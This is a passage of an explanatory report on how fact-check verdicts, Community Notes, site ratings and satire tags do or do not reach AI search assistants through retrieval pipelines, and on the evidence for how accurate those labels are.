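# How Language Models Should Weigh Third-Party Credibility Labels in Retrieved Content

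## Credibility labels and how they reach a language model

A credibility label is a third party's judgment of the truth, reliability or genre of a page, post or website. Fact-checkers, rating companies and social media users write these labels for people, who normally see the label and the content together. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot now fetch web pages while they answer questions, and some of those pages include labels. Developers therefore have to decide how much a label should affect an answer. That depends on who issued the label, how reliable it is, what it covers and whether it reaches the model when the page is fetched.

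Suppose a user asks about a claim spreading on social media that the local council has banned garden barbecues. The assistant retrieves three pages. The first is a neighbourhood group post with a photograph of an official-looking notice, and the platform has put a fact-checker's verdict, "false", across the picture. The second is an article on a humour site with the word "satire" above the headline. The third is a newspaper's account of a council meeting, and it has no label. Someone who opened all three in a browser could probably settle the question quickly. The model, however, receives text that several programs have already stripped and split up, and the words "false" and "satire" may be missing from it. The lack of a label on the third page doesn't show that the page is accurate, since most pages are unlabelled only because nobody has checked them.

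### Four kinds of label

A *verdict* is a fact-checker's conclusion on one claim, such as "false" or "missing context". Most fact-checkers are journalists at specialised organisations. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report 439 fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024 in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*. The verdict usually appears in the fact-checker's own article, on a different site from the claim. It appears on the claim itself only where a platform has agreed to show it. Meta had such an arrangement but ended it in the United States in January 2025, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2025).

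A *Community Note* is a correction or piece of context that users write and the platform shows on a post once raters of differing views find it helpful. X (then Twitter) started the scheme in 2021, and Meta and TikTok have since launched versions of it. Each note concerns one post. According to Augenstein and colleagues, notes usually supply missing context rather than a true-or-false verdict. A note on the barbecue photograph might read only, "The council changed its logo in 2019; this notice has the old one," leaving the reader or the model to draw the conclusion.

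A *site rating* scores a whole website. The best-known issuers are Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists grade sites on nine criteria. NewsGuard had rated more than 36,000 sources by June 2026 (NewsGuard, 2026). Its scores run from 0 to 100, and its rating levels range from "High Credibility" down to "Proceed with Caution", according to Mozilla's listing for the company's browser extension.

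A *satire tag* identifies a text's genre, marking it as a joke regardless of what its sentences assert. Publishers often tag their own work, in which case the label isn't strictly third-party, but it serves the same purpose for readers.

These labels differ in *label scope*, which is whether they apply to one claim, one image, one page or a whole site. In the barbecue case, the verdict covers a photograph. The post underneath might correctly report that the council is consulting residents about smoke, and the verdict does not apply to that sentence.

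### From the question to the answer

Assistants that search the web use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and the model writes its answer from a prompt that includes their text. The assistant first turns the user's question into search queries, often several at once. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide to AI search for website owners. In Google's example, the model turns a question about a lawn full of weeds into queries such as "best herbicides for lawns".

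A search engine then ranks candidate pages. Google's generated summaries, called AI Overviews, draw on the company's ordinary ranking systems, and Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes them as showing information that top web results back up. Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, set out the ranking formula at the Chinese search company Baidu in more detail. The score for a page *d* and a query *q* combines relevance, authority, freshness and quality. Authority depends only on the type of site:

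A(q, d) = g(s)

Here *s* is a category such as "government website" or "verified individual publisher", and *g* is a fixed rule that assigns each category a level. Every page on a site therefore has the same authority for every question. The result is a coarse in-house site rating that a fact-checker's verdict on a single page cannot change. Zhong and colleagues consider this signal too weak for AI search, because an authoritative site may be the wrong source for a particular fact. They also assess each document's source, whether the document is still current, and whether traceable evidence corroborates its claims.

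Next, a program extracts the text. A web page is an HTML file that contains the article along with menus, advertisements, recommended links and comments, and the program is designed to keep only the article. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers, shows the output as a title and a block of plain text.

Many systems then split the text into passages and score each one separately. Microsoft's *Optimizing Your Content for Inclusion in AI Search Answers* (2025) explains that Copilot breaks pages into small pieces, evaluates them for authority and relevance, and assembles an answer from pieces of several sites.

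The chosen passages go into the prompt with the user's question, and space there is limited. Zhong and colleagues write this limit as |X| ≤ B, where X is the assembled text and B is the budget, and their system removes duplicate and irrelevant material to stay within it. Anthropic's tool truncates pages that exceed a length set by the developer, and in a newer version Claude can write code that filters a page before any of it enters the prompt. The model then generates the answer, and the product adds links. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* covers how the company chooses which pages to link, how it checks that responses and links are accurate, and what publishers can do about a misattribution.

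When a model answers from retrieved content, a credibility label can affect the answer in two ways. It can be part of the text in the prompt, or it can influence which pages and passages reach the prompt. Developers can also use labels earlier, in training. A badge that appears beside the finished answer does not affect what the model writes.

### Labels in the text and code of a page

A label's position in the page's code largely determines whether it reaches the model. Writesonic, which sells tools for visibility in AI search, tested this in March 2026 with a page containing 62 invented code words, each in a different place in the HTML. It asked six assistants to visit the page and recorded which words they returned. The best assistant found 22. The test didn't include credibility labels, but labels sit in the same sorts of places.

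| Place on the page | A label that could sit there | Assistants that found the code word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visible text | "Satire" above a headline | 6 of 6 |
| Page title | "Fact check" at the start of the title | 5 of 6 |
| Text that styling hides (display:none) | A verdict inside a collapsed box | 5 of 6 |
| Description attached to an image (alt text) | A warning about the photograph | 3 of 6 |
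| Text that a script adds as the page loads | A platform's warning banner | 3 of 6 |
| Text that the style sheet generates | A badge in front of a headline | 0 of 6 |
| Another page shown in a frame | An embedded post with its Community Note | 0 of 6 |
| Structured data in the JSON-LD format | A fact-checker's machine-readable verdict | 0 of 6 |

These results suggest that the humour site's "satire" label will probably reach a language model if it is ordinary text. The "false" label across the photograph is more likely to be lost, because a platform may well add it by script or build it into an image. In Writesonic's test, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ran no scripts, and the other three assistants waited between half a second and three seconds for them. According to Anthropic's documentation, its fetch tool also does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser.

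However, single-page tests like this are noisy, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one cell of the table. Five months earlier, searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025*, from another company in the same trade, reported the opposite for Gemini, which found a price that appeared on the page only after a script ran. In that test, Claude found none of the eight prices, including those in plain view.

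A system that builds its own collection of pages may discard more than a live fetch does. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) describes an extractor from ProRata.ai that learns rules for each publisher from sample pages. It first removes scripts, styles and hidden elements from the samples. A language model then identifies which regions to keep and which to exclude, and a fixed program applies those rules to every new page. If the model misclassifies a warning box beside the article as a recommendation module, the program will drop the box from all of that publisher's pages. Liu and Srikanth list missing captions and overly aggressive noise removal among the failures that their evaluation step can reveal.

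The choice of extractor can also change what text reaches a model. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran different extractors ahead of the same filter and found that substantially different sets of pages survived. Models trained on the output differed by up to 10 percentage points on a test of questions about tables. The study concerned training data rather than live search, but both involve the same kind of extraction, so a fact-checker who puts claims and ratings in a table depends on the extractor to preserve them.

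### ClaimReview

Fact-checkers can add ClaimReview, a short block of code meant for machines to read, to their articles. It has separate fields for the claim and the rating, and it belongs to Schema.org, an open vocabulary for describing web content. A small group that included Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* developed the idea in 2015, and by Poynter's count fact-checkers have since tagged more than 250,000 articles with it. The code is on the fact-checker's page, not on the page that makes the false claim.

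For about ten years, ClaimReview was used mainly in Google Search. In *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, Google told publishers that the code could make a summary of their fact check appear in search results for the claim they had checked. These summaries received 120 million views in the European Union in the first half of 2024, according to an Indicator report reproduced in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*.

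Google (2025) announced on 12 June 2025 that it would phase out the display, along with six other types of structured data, saying that people did not use these features much. It said that page rankings would stay the same and that the change would not affect uses of the code outside Google Search. In September 2025 it also removed ClaimReview from its testing and reporting tools for site owners. A spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that this was a "minor cleanup" with no effect on traffic. Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish organisation Maldita said that Google had neither informed nor consulted fact-checkers. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact in Britain feared that their work would become just another result, which AI Overviews would push further down the page.

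The evidence on whether AI search products read a page's underlying code is indirect. Assistants that open a page directly seem mostly to ignore JSON-LD, the usual format for ClaimReview. None of the six assistants Writesonic tested reported the code word placed in JSON-LD, and none of the five systems searchVIU tested found a price that appeared only in JSON-LD. The Chancery Lane Project (2026), a legal non-profit that tried the format on its own website, described it as "largely invisible" to AI search and moved the same information into the visible text.

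Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) reports an experiment with the opposite result. Mark Williams-Cook invented a T-shirt company and put its address only in a block of made-up JSON-LD. ChatGPT and Perplexity both found the address. Since the block was not valid code, Williams-Cook concluded that the systems had read it as text. A ClaimReview block could reach a model in the same way. All of these tests used prices, addresses or nonsense words, so none establishes what happens to a fact-checker's verdict.

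Search engines can also read structured data earlier, when they index a page, but searchVIU notes that its test did not cover that stage. Google tells site owners in its guide that AI search does not require structured data and that they need no special Schema.org markup. But Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Bing/Copilot use schema for its LLMs* reports that Fabrice Canel of Microsoft confirmed that such markup helps the company's language models understand content. Google's guide does not mention ClaimReview, and Microsoft's gives products, reviews, FAQs and events as examples. So there is no good public evidence that any large AI search product treats ClaimReview as a verdict. An assistant that retrieves a fact-check article most likely takes the conclusion from its prose.

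ClaimReview may still be useful as a database. Poynter reports that some fact-checkers already use it to supply cues to chatbots, and Bill Adair of Duke University, who has promoted ClaimReview for years, urges them to keep tagging for that reason. Google also said in 2025 that it would keep Fact Check Explorer, its search tool for fact checks. A developer who wanted verdicts could look up a claim in such a database instead of relying on a general search to find the right page.

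### Ratings in a database and badges for the reader

Most site ratings are stored in the issuer's database, and an AI company has to license the data and decide where to use it. NewsGuard's *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024) describes a partnership under which Copilot can use the company's ratings, and its catalogue of known false claims, to "inform its output". That phrase could mean that the ratings affect ranking, are added to the prompt, or are used to screen the finished answer. In describing its services for AI developers, NewsGuard mentions using the ratings for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the catalogue for checking output. The case study is from March 2024, so it is weak evidence for what Copilot does now.

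NewsGuard launched its own chatbot in June 2026 with a much simpler design. It draws answers only from the 12,000 sources that the company rates as generally reliable, so the model behind it receives no text from low-scoring sites and doesn't have to weigh low scores.

On 12 May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced in a press release headline that its ratings "Now Appear in ChatGPT and Gemini Responses", but the ratings seem to reach only paying readers, not the models. NewsGuard had changed its browser extension so that subscribers, who pay $4.95 a month, see a score next to each source the chatbot cites. In the company's example, ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100 beside the link. ChatGPT had already used TASS by the time the score appeared. In the press release, NewsGuard does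 not describe supplying ratings to OpenAI or Google, and it presents the extension as a remedy for chatbots that rely on unreliable publishers.

A later NewsGuard audit gives some idea of what readers without the extension see. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises the results for seven chatbots and 168 answers about American elections. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that presents itself as local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Copilot cited these sites in 54.2% of its answers, so if it still uses NewsGuard's data, having that data did not prevent the citations. The figures should be treated with some caution because NewsGuard sells a product that addresses the problem it measured.

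Google has been adding its own source labels. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* describes a "Preferred" label for publishers the user has chosen and a "Highly Cited" label for original reporting that other outlets often reference. Both are meant to help the person reading the results, and "Preferred" reflects the user's taste more than anyone's judgment of reliability.

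### Labels that come apart from their claims

A label that survives extraction can still be separated from the text it applies to when the page is split into passages. *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) criticises the usual method of cutting a page into passages and matching each against the query, because it ignores the page's structure and can discard highly relevant text. On the humour site from earlier, the word "satire" appears above the headline, but the sentence that best matches the user's question, about £200 fines for grilling sausages, is in the sixth paragraph. The passage about the fines therefore goes into the prompt without the label. The risk is worse for fact-check articles, because they often quote the false claim near the top and reach their conclusion much later, so a passage from the opening may look like support for the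 claim.

A verdict or note added yesterday may also be missing because the model receives an older copy of the page. Anthropic's fetch tool caches pages, and Google Cloud's *URL context*, the documentation for Gemini's page-reading tool, warns that the tool's index may be out of date.

Copies of a story on other sites can stay uncorrected for years after the original is corrected. In the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, the Welsh journalist Ben Black describes how he made up a story in 2020 that Guinness World Records had recognised the town of Cwmbran for its density of roundabouts. He marked it as an April Fools' prank that same afternoon, but by the next day a larger news site had picked it up, and he could not get that version taken down. In 2025 he found the claim presented as fact in a Google AI Overview, with a driving website's article on the same story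 beneath it. Black labelled the story himself, and the BBC's account does not establish which copy Google's system used. But a third party's label on the original page would have had the same weakness, because it would not have appeared on the copies.

The last problem is that a model can mistake what a label applies to. When an extractor turns the neighbourhood post into plain text, the "false" that the platform laid across the photograph becomes a separate word near the top, above everything the post's author wrote, with nothing tying it to the picture. A model could reasonably take it as a verdict on the whole post and discount the accurate sentence about the smoke consultation. How often this happens is unknown. A model could also make the opposite mistake, applying a rating of a whole site to a single claim. A score of 15 for TASS sums up the agency's record and does not settle whether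 a given border crossing was open on a given day.

In principle, ClaimReview solved this problem, because each block names the exact claim that its rating is about. Google's display rules made it somewhat less effective. The search-industry writer Roger Montti reported in 2021 that a page qualified for the display only if it had a single ClaimReview element, which gave fact-checkers who had examined several claims in one article a reason to tag only one. To apply the verdict correctly, a model would still need the field that links a rating to its claim, but most assistants discard the part of the page that contains it.

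## How accurate fact-check verdicts, site ratings and satire tags are

Fact-checkers' error rates are hard to measure because an independent record of the truth rarely exists. For many disputed claims, the fact check is the most careful investigation anyone has done. Researchers therefore measure how often fact-checkers agree, ask outside experts to review the work, or count the verdicts that issuers correct or users overturn on appeal.

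Agreement between fact-checkers is the easiest of these to measure. If two organisations reach the same verdict separately, that verdict probably doesn't depend on one journalist's habits. But both may have relied on the same mistaken source, and they don't always work separately. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a claim from April 2021 that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. The fact-checking site Snopes rated it "unproven". Three days later PolitiFact, another fact-checker, rated it "false" in an article that cited Snopes.

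An expert who repeats a fact check from scratch can catch an error that two fact-checkers share, but the work is slow and samples are small. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) rechecked ten statements by Donald Trump on which both PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* had published verdicts. The four researchers avoided all published fact checks and agreed unanimously on eight statements and by three to one on the other two. Their conclusions matched the published ones. Ten statements are too few to establish a low error rate, because a fact-checker who was wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

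Outside experts also assess whole fact-checking organisations. Gehrke and Heinrich (2026), in *Studying the Work of External Assessors Behind Fact-Checking Organizations*, interviewed 16 assessors and advisory board members who do this for the International Fact-Checking Network and its European counterpart. A favourable assessment is a reason to trust an organisation, but it does not show how often its verdicts are wrong.

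Corrections and appeals show that some verdicts were wrong, but they don't reveal errors that nobody noticed or contested. Judging accuracy by them also makes an organisation that readily corrects its mistakes look worse than one that never does.

### How often fact-checkers agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column on statements by candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. PolitiFact uses a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire", and the *Post* awards between one and four "Pinocchios". The two rarely examined the same statement. According to an archived encyclopaedia article, *Fact checking*, PolitiFact issued 1,178 verdicts and the *Post* 325, with only 77 statements in common.

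For the shared statements, Lim calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of statements on which the two agreed, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a kappa of 0.52. Two checkers would get that score if, for example, they agreed 71% of the time when chance alone would produce 40% agreement. Lim considered this much too low by the standards of social science. But basic kappa gives the same weight to a disagreement between "false" and "mostly false" as to one between "false" and "true", so many small differences can produce a mediocre score. The published version of the paper fits that explanation,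 since the two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, and much less on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false".

Earlier studies of small, hand-picked samples had reached opposite conclusions about whether fact-checkers agree. Lee and colleagues recount that Michelle Amazeen found fact-checkers consistent on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 elections. Morgan Marietta and colleagues compared three fact-checkers on climate change, racism and the national debt. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism.

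Lee and colleagues then collected 11,639 fact checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used a program to pair claims with similar wording. The program matched 749 of the Snopes claims to claims in PolitiFact's archive. The two sites' ratings were identical for 521 of these, or 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason the ratings differed.

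| Why the ratings differed | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has categories that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | "Miscaptioned", "scam" and "satire" |
| The fact-checkers focused on different things | 59 | Whether Congress gave itself a 21% pay rise: "false" and "mostly false" |
| The claims were not really the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot: "true". Only one person died that day: "false" |
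| One fact-checker published before the evidence was in | 13 | The DMX claim: "unproven" and "false" |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | What Ben Carson had said about voter fraud |

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, with one real contradiction in 749 claims. That count is generous, because "unproven" and "false" mean different things to someone who wants to know whether DMX had been vaccinated. The 57 pairs that matched different claims should not have counted as disagreements, and excluding them raises the share of identical ratings to 75%. The researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, so the 521 pairs with identical ratings may also include mismatched claims. Overall, the two fact-checkers almost never contradicted each other but gave different ratings about a quarter of the time.

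Markowitz and colleagues studied only Trump's statements. They searched the *Washington Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump claims for 513 statements that he made as president and that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. The database contained 77.4% of those statements. For the 109 statements graded on both scales, the grades had a moderate correlation of 0.45. Agreement was nearly perfect for statements PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but those it rated "half true" received a seemingly random number of Pinocchios from the *Post*. Only six pairs of grades were two categories apart.

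Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Their data could hardly have produced any other result, because the *Post*'s database leaves out statements that the newspaper judged to be true. If PolitiFact called a statement false and the *Post* found it accurate, it would be missing from the database, and the study would treat it as one the *Post* had not selected. This may have happened, since the database lacked 35% of PolitiFact's "half true" statements but only about 20% of those with worse ratings.

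Two further checks partly make up for this. Markowitz and colleagues searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and found only one. They also searched Snopes and FactCheck.org for 100 randomly chosen statements that PolitiFact had rated. Snopes had covered eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither site disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of them was true.

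### Why the middle grades are less consistent

When a claim is plainly false, one piece of evidence can settle it. To give a grade in the middle of the scale, a fact-checker must decide which part of a statement matters most and how misleading an omission is, so two fact-checkers can accept the same facts and still give different grades. Both fact-checkers of the claim about a congressional pay rise found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact softened its rating to "mostly false" because the same spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets.

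The *Post* and PolitiFact disagreed more about Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection. The *Post* gave it four Pinocchios, its harshest grade, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State.

The rating scales add some noise. PolitiFact's "pants on fire" means that a statement is both false and ridiculous, and ridiculousness is a matter of taste. Writers may also apply the same scale differently. Lee and colleagues report in an appendix that some Snopes writers gave more extreme ratings and others more middling ones, though this may only mean that they covered different subjects. Lim adds that politicians are sometimes deliberately ambiguous, so a fact-checker has to decide what they meant before checking it.

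Fact-checkers use "false" in much the same way but differ on what "half true" means, so the explanation in the article is a better guide to a "half true" claim than the grade.

### Appeals and corrections

Facebook demotes posts that match a fact-checker's verdict of misinformation, showing them to fewer people. Users can complain, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the company to publish the results. The figures below cover only the EU and come from Meta's 2024 and 2025 reports, both titled *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook*. The percentages are calculated from Meta's totals.

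| Fact-checked misinformation | April to September 2024 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demotions | 18,989,014 | 8,982,386 |
| Complaints | 172,550 | 207,579 |
| Demotions lifted after a complaint | 5,440 | 9,303 |
| Share of complaints that succeeded | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Demotions lifted, as a share of all demotions | 0.03% | 0.10% |

Neither percentage is the error rate of fact-checkers, because complainants are not a random sample and most people whose posts Facebook demotes never complain. Some complaints also concern demotions from an earlier period. Meta cautions about a related measure that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

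The figures also count posts rather than verdicts. In the second half of 2024, Meta used just over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of Facebook content in the EU, or roughly 180 posts per article, so a single wrong verdict can produce hundreds of wrong labels. Software does most of the matching of verdicts to posts, and accounted for almost all demotions in the 2024 figures and 78% in those for 2025. A successful complaint might therefore mean that the fact-checker was wrong, or that the software attached a correct verdict to the wrong post.

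Complaints about fact-checks succeed far less often than complaints about Facebook's other demotions. In the first half of 2025, the company lifted 56% of the contested demotions for nudity and 59% of those for violent or graphic content. Fact-checkers' verdicts may be more accurate than Facebook's automatic classifiers. But more fact-checking errors may also survive an appeal, because a reviewer can quickly see that a photograph contains no nudity but has to reopen a journalist's investigation to overturn a verdict.

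Fact-checkers sometimes withdraw their own verdicts. In September 2020 PolitiFact published a fact check that relied partly on researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated the virus that causes Covid-19. In May 2021 it removed the article from its database. Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers* quotes the editor's note, which said that the researchers' assertion had become "more widely disputed" and that a fuller review would follow. The original verdict had been more certain than the evidence allowed, though the withdrawal did not establish that anyone had engineered the virus. An AI system that saved the verdict in 2020 and never checked it again would have kept treating the question as settled.

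### Judgment in choosing and grading claims

Some critics object to fact-checkers' methods as well as their individual mistakes. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers present their own judgments as facts. They said that fact-checkers choose statements without a systematic method, give one grade to a sentence that contains several claims, and rate predictions and causal claims that the evidence cannot settle.

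Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly, and had generalised from anecdotes. She also reported that established fact-checkers usually agree. Uscinski responded that agreement proves little, because fact-checkers who share a political outlook would agree even when they were wrong.

In discussing Lim's draft, Poynter (2017) described choosing a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one, and warned that editors' standards may drift. Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, admitted that ratings aren't perfect but still defended them.

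The Carson case supports Uscinski and Butler. Carson wrote in 2014 that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. People later claimed he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought that was what he had meant and rated the claim "mostly true". PolitiFact pointed out that "anyone" could include any American and rated it "mostly false". More evidence would not have settled the matter, because the two disagreed about how to read the same sentence.

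But the objection that fact-checkers share a bias is much weaker for many everyday fact checks. Whether a flood photograph was taken this year or in 2011 doesn't depend on a fact-checker's politics. Shared bias is more plausible for claims about the causes of inflation, so agreement between fact-checkers should count for less there.

Meta gave bias among fact-checkers as a reason for ending its American fact-checking programme. According to Augenstein and colleagues, fact-checkers dispute the charge and point to their regular internal and external reviews. Studies of agreement between fact-checkers can't easily settle the dispute. Markowitz and colleagues tried to repeat their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, but PolitiFact had rated only 11 of his statements "half true" or worse, and six of those were in the *Post*'s list.

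### Selection of claims

Fact-checkers look for claims that are likely to be wrong. PolitiFact considers whether a statement is verifiable, significant and likely to be repeated, whether it sounds wrong or misleading, and whether an ordinary person would wonder if it was true. FactCheck.org usually drops a claim once it appears accurate. Most published verdicts are therefore negative. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's fact checks, and 29% of those by Snopes, ended in "true" or "mostly true". These percentages reflect which claims the two organisations choose to check, so they are weak evidence of how honest politicians or websites are in general.

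A fact-checker's error rate does not carry over to ordinary pages, because the share of "false" verdicts that are mistaken depends on how many of the checked claims are false. Suppose a checking method catches 95% of false claims and wrongly labels 5% of true ones false (these numbers are invented). A fact-checker applies it to 1,000 suspicious claims, of which 800 are false. The method labels 760 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones false, so only about 1% of its "false" verdicts are mistaken. A developer then applies the same method to 1,000 claims from ordinary web pages, of which 20 are false. It labels 19 of the false claims and 49 of the true ones false, so about 72% of its "false" verdicts are mistaken, although the method has not changed. Anyone who trains a classifier on fact-checkers' verdicts and applies it to the whole web faces this problem.

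The choice of claims can also make fact-checking look easier or harder than it is. Augenstein and colleagues note that when platforms pay by the number of fact checks, organisations have a reason to pick simple claims. An organisation that concentrates on the most disputed statements of an election campaign will probably make more mistakes than one that checks simple claims, even if its staff are better.

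The number of active fact-checking projects fell from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in June 2026, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). More than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 started. Fact-checkers seldom examine the same claim, so most verdicts cannot be compared with another fact-checker's.

### Site ratings

Website ratings also have no answer key to be checked against, so the main evidence for their accuracy is how well they agree with each other. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 sites. These included ratings from the companies NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, and from professional fact-checkers who had rated 60 sites for an earlier study. The correlations between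 pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers statistically estimated the missing scores, a single underlying scale accounted for 68% of the variation. So the raters seem to be measuring something in common, even though their criteria differ.

A correlation only shows that raters rank sites similarly. They can still give the same site very different scores, as in these examples. Lin and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

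| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *USA Today* | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

All three raters put *USA Today* at or near the top, but they disagree about Common Dreams, a left-wing American site. Media Bias/Fact Check places it well above the right-wing Breitbart, while the professional fact-checkers place it below Breitbart.

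These differences matter when a developer picks a cut-off. NewsGuard treats a score below 60 out of 100 as a sign that a site fails basic standards. The same threshold would exclude 29% of the sites rated by Ad Fontes Media and 80% of those rated by the professional fact-checkers. Part of the gap arises because the fact-checkers' list consisted mostly of low-quality sites.

A site missing from a list of unreliable sites may still be unreliable. The Iffy index, one of the six sets, names only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it a perfect score of 1. That included the conspiracy site What Does It Mean, which Media Bias/Fact Check scored 0.11 and the professional fact-checkers scored 0.

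All this evidence comes from comparing ratings with other ratings. Lin and colleagues did not check a sample of articles from each site, and they acknowledge that any bias shared by all the raters would remain in the combined score.

Even a perfectly accurate site rating would be weak evidence about a single article, because it is a kind of average and articles on the same site vary. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often republish reports from reputable agencies such as the Associated Press. If a site posts 50 stories a day, of which 40 are agency reports and five are invented, it deserves a terrible rating for the five, but a story picked at random is still probably accurate. Similarly, a newspaper with an excellent record occasionally prints something false.

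Some of the criteria for rating sites aren't about accuracy. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard's nine criteria include whether a site corrects its errors and whether it separates news from opinion. A site can lose points on both and still report a given story accurately. Ratings also go out of date as sites change owners or editors, and Lin and colleagues recommend recalculating them regularly to spot sites in decline.

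### Satire tags

There is much less evidence about satire tags. The publisher usually applies the tag, as the humour site did in the barbecue example, and publishers generally know whether they are joking. Fact-checkers also apply it to other people's work. Outside fact-checkers can rate content on Meta's platforms as "satire", and Snopes has a category for it. PolitiFact's scale has no such category, so PolitiFact might rate a joke as "false" and Snopes might rate the same joke as "satire" without either being wrong.

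There seems to be no published error rate for satire tags on live pages. Meta's complaint figures don't separate satire from other fact-checked content. There is also no reliable estimate of how much satire is tagged. As the Cwmbran roundabout story showed, a publisher's own label may be missing when the text appears on other sites.

Satire can be hard to tell from fake news. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, describe an earlier collection of 283 fake news articles and 203 satirical ones. Agreement between its human annotators was about 0.69, and labelling accuracy was 84%. They trained ten small language models to tell satire from misleading or manipulated content, using 20,000 Reddit post titles, and the best model was right 87.6% of the time. The models saw only the titles, which averaged 83 characters, and a full article would often have made the joke clearer. But satire made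 up half of the test, and it is much rarer on the open web, so a larger share of the satire tags applied there would be wrong.

Satire tags are hard to assign accurately, partly because satire and fake news differ mainly in the writer's intention. Both contain false statements in the style of a news report. An outsider has to infer the intention from the text and the site, and a publisher who wants to deceive can call a hoax satire. The tag also doesn't show whether the events behind the joke are real. An article about £200 fines for grilling sausages may invent the fines but refer to a smoke consultation that the council is actually holding.

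Automatic satire tags may be least reliable for local humour. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked language models to explain articles from *The Onion*, an American satirical site, and *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian one. They did not test whether the models could detect satire. All four small models identified the type of narrator less accurately in the Australian articles, by 8 to 28 percentage points. Unfamiliar references may be the cause, although the two sites also differ in style and subject. Two much stronger models identified the narrator correctly in 95% and 98% of the Australian articles they read, according to the AI model that graded the answers.

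## How Community Notes are selected and how reliable they are

A formula uses volunteers' ratings to determine which Community Notes appear under a post, without an editor's approval. X publishes the formula's code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Meta and TikTok have released neither, so most of the research is about X.

Contributors rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The note then has one of three statuses: "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings". X shows notes with "helpful" status to everyone and hides the rest from ordinary users.

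### The scoring model

The core of the system is a model that predicts how a person *u* will rate a note *n*. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives it as:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

The first term, μ, is the overall mean, about 0.17 on X. The rater's generosity, iᵤ, is how readily that person calls notes helpful. The note's helpfulness, iₙ, is the score that matters for publication. The last two numbers represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and when they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating.

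A program estimates all these numbers together, about nine million of them, by looking for the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. Nobody enters the raters' politics, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that viewpoint matches politics closely, with left-leaning raters mostly below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

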